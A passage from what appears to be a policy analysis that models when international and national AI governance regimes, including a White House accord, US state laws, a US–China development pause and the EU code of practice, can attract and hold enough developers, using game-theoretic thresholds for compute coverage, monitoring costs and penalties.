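| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost starts to exceed the gain at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two countries would rather race than pay for inspections.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
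| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, the calculation ends at month 31.8, because a secret project that started later could not catch up before Gan's 36-month pause ended.

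A follower that has the leader's compute and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement becomes possible at half the baseline cost, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

### How far to trust the dates

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the 12 months that the follower has to respond to a secret advance by the leader. Gan also assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which is somewhat fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and slower growth would give the pause more time.

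The follower's compute matters more. In Gan's figures, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 Chinese firms will have about a sixth of American compute, or a twelfth under strict controls. Gan's results for more equal rivals imply that a pause would last about three months if the ratio is a sixth and seven months if it is a twelfth. This comparison is rough because it treats each country's compute as one research program, but it suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for the two countries that matter most.

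The chance of catastrophe also affects when the pause holds. The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance if both countries race and 10 percent if neither does. Gan's own scenario assumes that racing carries an 80 percent risk. At that level, a leader that discovers cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after six months of safety research, and the pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

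In the model, a follower succeeds if it overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader waits out the 36 months and restarts, it still reaches the final level of ability first. A secret lead is therefore worth having only if the follower can use it before then, for example in a military crisis.

At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

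The shrinking window also raises the coverage that a regime needs. In the earlier formula for one developer, a cheater had a 50 percent chance of a sanction. Suppose that is the chance of catching it within the first 12-month window. If inspectors keep working at the same rate, the chance falls to 39 percent after a year and 28 percent after two. With a free-riding gain of 0.4, the lowest coverage at which a fine can both deter cheating and keep joining worthwhile then rises from 65 percent to 70 and then 80. The three largest labs would be enough for the first year, but the regime would need Meta before the end of the second. (Gan does not make this calculation, and it joins two models that nobody designed to fit together.)

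In Gan's model, the window shortens because compute grows, so members could keep it from shortening by not adding chips during the pause. They would give up revenue and would have to stop outsiders from buying the chips instead.

### A review procedure

None of the works discussed here gives a full schedule for reviewing coverage. The schedule below follows from the calculations above, and its trigger levels are suggestions.

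| What to track | How often | Change that should prompt action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective coverage | Every quarter | Less than five points above the joining threshold | Wider coverage |
| Largest pool of compute under one outsider | Every quarter | Enough to reach the compute limit within three months | Wider coverage, or denial of chips |
| Compute needed to match a fixed set of test results | Every quarter | Half of what it was when members set the limit | A compute limit half as high |
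| Response window | Every quarter during a pause | Too short for inspectors to catch a cheater with the agreed probability | Stronger monitoring, or an earlier end to the pause |
| Release of a dangerous model, or efficient frontier training across many sites | At once | Any confirmed case | Monitoring of smaller clusters |

Quarterly reviews are frequent enough if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, since it then halves in about seven and a half months. The halving time drops to under four months at 10-fold a year and to two months at 60-fold, when a quarterly review would always be late. Reviewers should also measure how much work outsiders' chips can do when running models, since that capacity has been growing faster than raw compute.

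With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a regime fails the second test once a single outsider has about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's site at Horinger has an estimated 81,000, so a regime without China would fail the test from the start.

Reviewers should count outside compute directly. If they instead subtract members' chips from an estimated world total of 53 million, a 10 percent error in that total would be 5.3 million chips, twice the 5 percent remainder they are trying to measure. Public sources can't yet support a direct count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which relies on satellite images and permits, covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, up from 26 percent in March. The sites it misses are likely to be the smaller ones, where a remainder would be hardest to find. Members would have to add customs data, chipmakers' sales records and their own intelligence.

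The regime should write its responses in advance and apply them unless members vote to stop them, because a late response may be useless. If tightening required a vote, any government could delay it while its own developers were ahead. For example, the compute limit could fall 3-fold a year by default, and reviewers could slow or speed the decline as evidence comes in.

Each response also changes the joining threshold, so reviewers have to recalculate it afterwards. A lower compute limit brings more training runs under the rules. If that raises the cost of compliance from 0.20 to 0.30, the threshold rises from 0.65 to 0.76 for a lab with a lead worth 0.3, a free-riding gain of 0.4 and an outsider penalty of 0.5. The three largest labs could meet a threshold of 0.65 but not 0.76.

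## Calculate the threshold for three regimes

In the running example, a lead worth 0.3, a free-riding gain of 0.4 and an outsider penalty of 0.5 gave a joining threshold of 0.65. If the regime loses 10 percent of its covered compute to leakage, it needs coverage on paper of 0.65 / 0.9, or about 72 percent. The three largest labs hold 73.6 percent of the five leading labs' compute, which is just enough.

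At that coverage a member earns only slightly more than an outsider, 0.242 against 0.234, and leakage above about 11 percent would make the outsider better off. If Meta joins too, a member earns 0.36 and an outsider 0.22. Negotiators who believe these numbers should therefore try to get four labs to join.

Real regimes differ from the example mainly in their demands on developers. The White House accord calls for audits, American law could make audits compulsory, and an agreement between the United States and China could stop frontier development. The thresholds for all three are illustrative because, although the coverage figures come from estimates of real chips, most of the payoffs are assumptions. Many come from Gan's scenario, in which racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A payoff of 1 is again a level lab's expected stake, here when everyone follows the rules.

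### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Nvidia and the companies that run the five leading labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls that it asks of companies:

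1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

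The original text also had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

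When compute is counted by user, the accord covers 100 percent of the five leading labs' combined compute. Chinese companies held about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Adding all of these to the total lowers coverage to 77 percent, a cautious figure because Chinese companies don't use all their chips for frontier models. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Their absence from the accord doesn't affect coverage when compute is counted by user.

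Audits cost little compared with what the labs stand to gain. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is OpenAI's stake, a compliance cost of 0.005 of it is $7 billion, which is generous for an auditor, an internal team and a board committee. Monitoring also uses compute. A 5 percent overhead would delay a lab by less than two weeks and give a rival a lead worth about 0.01. OpenAI's 20 percent overhead would give a rival a lead worth about 0.04.

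The benefit depends on how dangerous racing is. If the accord led every lab to double the share of compute it devotes to safety, from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of surviving the race in Gan's model would rise from 25 to 32.5 percent. Full coverage would then be worth 0.23 to each lab. If racing carried only a 25 percent risk and the same safety work reduced the danger in proportion, full coverage would be worth only 0.05. Outsiders get half the benefit in the middle case, as in the running example.

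With these values and no penalty, the joining threshold is 0.015 / 0.115, or 13 percent. If auditors can check only four fifths of the members' compute, the accord must cover 16 percent on paper. It covers far more than that, so a signatory has little reason to withdraw.

### What the audits can achieve

The accord may keep its members but do little to reduce risk. In Gan's racing model, it doesn't slow the labs because it leaves their reasons to race unchanged. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change those reasons either. Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail because each lab would do better by speeding up again.

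Audits can still lower risk without slowing anyone, and Gan's figures support this. When all three labs double their safety share, they also race harder, raising capability research from 50 to 59 percent of their compute, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent at the old speed. The labs would then speed up, raising it to 66 percent and undoing about a quarter of the gain.

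Both results assume that the audits change what labs do. Gan does not model the auditors' work, and the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. The accord also fails the test for deterring cheating, because a member that can easily hide a shortcut faces no fine for taking it. If the audits were poor, members would still stay in the accord, but it would lose most of its value.

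Gan's model has one way to slow the labs without a speed limit, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the value of a lead in the threshold formula would drop to zero, and each lab would slow to the pace of the strictest common rule. Real publication would fall well short of this, since labs would delay releases and keep some work private. Foreign rivals would also get the findings, an effect the model leaves out.

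### Binding American law

Three states have already passed laws with duties similar to the accord's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

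New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

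The fines are far too small to deter a leading lab by themselves. A month's lead is worth about 0.025 of a company's stake, or $35 billion if the stake is $1.4 trillion. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals the value of a little over a minute's lead. A violation can also damage a company's reputation and help people who sue it.

Suppose Congress passed a law that imposed the same duties and let auditors delay releases, by a month on average. A lab that secretly skipped the process would gain about 0.03, including the compliance cost it avoided. If inspectors catch half of all cheaters and wrongly sanction 6 percent of honest labs, the fine must exceed 0.03 / 0.44, or about 0.068. For OpenAI that is $95 billion. Wrongful fines of that size would cost an honest lab 0.004 on average. Congress is unlikely to approve such a fine, but it could give regulators the power to stop sales, which would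 hurt a lab about as much.

A ban on sales would also deter labs from moving abroad. The commercial prize makes up half of a level lab's stake in Gan's model. If American customers provide 40 percent of that prize, which is a guess, a lab shut out of the American market loses 0.20. The threshold is then 0.034 / 0.315, or 0.11. This is lower than the accord's threshold even though the law burdens labs more, because the penalty outweighs the extra burden. The true threshold may be lower still, since the formula assumes that a penalty grows with coverage, while the United States could close its whole market on the first day.

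American developers can't opt out of a federal law, so the threshold here applies only to developers that could move abroad and foreign developers deciding whether to comply. The law would cover about 77 percent of the compute used by leading American labs and Chinese companies, or 72 percent of the world's recently acquired compute if it applied only to data centers in the United States.

### A pause by the United States and China

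The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more demanding regime, Plan A. As Gan summarizes it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent.

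About 82 percent of recently acquired compute is located in the two countries. The remaining 18 percent would be a serious gap in a five-year pause, although the United States could cover part of it by applying the pause to American companies' data centers abroad.

For an actor outside the pause, such as a third country or a developer that moves there, Gan's strictest rule for labs is the closest guide. If a lab's stake under that rule is 1, its stake in a race is 0.30, so the pause is worth 0.70. Breaking the rule moderately was worth 0.71, while a lab that simply returned to full speed would gain 0.41, and one that was certain to win the prize and ignored the danger would gain 1.0. Losing access to both chips and markets would penalize an outsider by about 0.6, as calculated earlier.

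The compliance cost stays at 0.20, as in the running example. It could be 0.34 if members had to pay for as much monitoring as Gan's example needs at its start. The fine that deters cheating has to rise with the gain from cheating, so mistaken sanctions cost an honest member 0.12. The threshold is

(0.20 + 0.12 + 0.71) / (0.70 + 0.6 − 0.35) = 1.03 / 0.95 = 1.08

An outsider with these payoffs would stay out even if everyone else joined.

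The United States and China face a different choice, because the pause ends if either refuses. Joining is worth 0.70 × 0.82 − 0.32, or about 0.25 more than an open race, so both should sign. But if they think racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the pause is worth only 0.16 and joining leaves them about 0.19 worse off. Similarly, in Gan's separate two-country model, if the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a pause is sustainable for only about the first three days at the baseline cost of monitoring.

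Even the safety benefit is uncertain. In Gan's model, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish development ends the danger for both. If each country's own project remains dangerous until it finishes, the chance is still 79 percent.

Five years is also far longer than the 18.9 months that the pause holds in Gan's main example. By 2035 China might have caught up with the United States, which would leave each side less time to respond to a secret project. With the two sides equal, the pause would hold for 12.4 months if a secret project needed 12 months at full speed to gain a decisive lead, and for 22.8 months if it needed 18. Plan A's audits and transparent research might make monitoring cheap enough to extend these periods, but nobody has shown that they could extend them to 60 months.

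### The results side by side

The table gives the low, middle and high value of each input. It also gives the coverage on paper that the regime needs when that input is at its low value and at its high value, with every other input at its middle value. No regime can reach a coverage figure above 100.

| Input | Accord | Coverage needed (%) | American law | Coverage needed (%) | US–China pause | Coverage needed (%) |
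|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at middle values | – | 16 | – | 11 | – | 115 |
| Compliance cost (C) | 0.001, 0.005, 0.02 | 12, 33 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.02 | 10, 16 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.34 | 104, 131 |
| Mistaken sanctions (e) | 0, 0, 0.005 | 16, 22 | 0.001, 0.004, 0.008 | 10, 13 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.23 | 104, 128 |
| Value of a lead (L) | 0.002, 0.01, 0.04 | 8, 49 | 0.01, 0.025, 0.08 | 6, 30 | 0.41, 0.71, 1.0 | 82, 148 |
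| Benefit at any coverage (V₀) | 0, 0, 0.005 | 16, 11 | 0, 0, 0.005 | 11, 10 | 0, 0, 0.20 | 115, 93 |
| Benefit from full coverage (ΔV) | 0.05, 0.23, 0.46 | 75, 8 | 0.05, 0.23, 0.46 | 16, 8 | 0.16, 0.70, 0.80 | 161, 110 |
| Share of ΔV that outsiders get (W/ΔV) | 25%, 50%, 75% | 11, 33 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 10, 14 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 97, 141 |
| Outsider penalty (P) | 0, 0, 0.05 | 16, 11 | 0, 0.20, 0.30 | 31, 9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 169, 95 |
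| Leakage and unchecked compute (ℓ) | 5%, 20%, 50% | 14, 26 | 1%, 5%, 13% | 11, 12 | 1%, 6%, 13% | 110, 125 |

The high V₀ in each column cancels the whole compliance cost. It could come from government goodwill for the accord, savings from replacing several state laws for the law, and payments from other members for the pause. For the law and the pause, the low and high values of mistaken sanctions assume that inspectors wrongly sanction 1 and 10 percent of honest members, respectively. The high ΔV for the accord and the law assumes that labs spend a quarter of their compute on safety. For the pause, the high ΔV is the running example's 0.80, which leaves room for members to share compute.

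The accord passes every test in the table. It comes closest to failing when racing is less dangerous, because labs then gain little from one another's audits. In that case it needs 75 percent coverage and has about 77 percent. If monitoring also took 20 percent more compute, no level of coverage would be enough. Labs might still stay for political reasons, since publicly leaving a voluntary accord could prompt Congress to pass stricter rules.

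American law has a larger margin for error. Even without a ban on sales, it needs to cover only 31 percent of frontier compute, and the estimate of its coverage could be off by half without changing the result.

The pause fails at its middle values, but any one of four changes would bring it within reach. It would need 82 percent coverage, almost exactly the share the two countries host, if a defector could do no better than return to full speed. It would need 93 percent if members paid all of a newcomer's compliance costs, 95 percent if the penalty left outsiders no chance of winning, and 97 percent if more of the benefit were restricted to members. Limiting defectors to full speed and leaving outsiders no chance of winning would together lower the requirement to 68 percent. Lower leakage doesn't make the pause workable, so better customs enforcement alone would be the wrong place to start.

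### Adding a speed limit to the law

The law and the pause have different thresholds mostly because they demand different things. The threshold rises quickly if the same American law also includes Gan's rule, which delays every lab by up to 12 months. The lead from breaking that rule is worth 0.3 to a lab that thinks its own speed adds a fifth as much danger as Gan assumes. The slower pace also raises the value of full coverage to about 0.51.

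| What the law requires | Value of a lead (L) | Coverage needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that delay a release by a month | 0.025 | 11 |
| A 12-month delay, if labs accept Gan's estimate of the danger | 0.065 | 18 |
| The same delay, if labs think the danger is a fifth as large | 0.30 | 80 |
| The same delay, if labs see no added danger | 0.37 | 98 |

The American law's 77 percent coverage is more than enough for audits but just short of the 80 percent needed for a speed limit on skeptical labs, so the speed limit would need a Chinese counterpart. Even if every Chinese developer were covered, coverage without OpenAI would be only 78 percent. The limit therefore needs both leading states and nearly all of the leading developers. If the labs came to share Gan's view of the danger, two large labs would be enough.

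A speed limit may also create antitrust trouble that audits mostly avoid. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to delay their products would raise more concerns, so Congress would probably have to authorize it.

### What the EU's code shows about large markets

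The American calculation assumes that a sales ban lets a large market extend its rules to developers elsewhere. The European Union is a test of this assumption because it hosts only part of the 18 percent of compute outside the United States and China.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they trained them. To help companies comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the safety and security chapter agree to assess and reduce severe risks, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents.

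OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

The safety chapter's signatories use 84 percent of the five leading labs' compute, or 64 percent if the total includes every chip that Chinese companies held. Both figures are several times the EU's own share. Microsoft and Amazon also joined the European regime but not the White House accord.

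This is good evidence that a large market can spread a standard that is easy to meet, but weaker evidence that it can force a standard on a developer that objects. Meta refused the code and kept selling in Europe, which the AI Act allows if a company shows that it complies with the Act in some other way. Most of the signatories had promised similar safety work before the code existed, so signing may have changed little. Meta later wrote the first draft of the White House accord and signed it, according to the reports that Stan cites. It evidently objected to the code's particular rules, or to the regulator behind them, more than to audits.

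Closing the European market would be a stronger penalty. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the commercial prize, again a guess, losing it would cost a level lab 0.10. That is several times the cost of audits but only a third of what a skeptical lab gains by ignoring a 12-month speed limit, so such a lab would give up its European customers to keep its lead. A sales ban alone would deter it only if Europe accounted for more than 60 percent of the prize.
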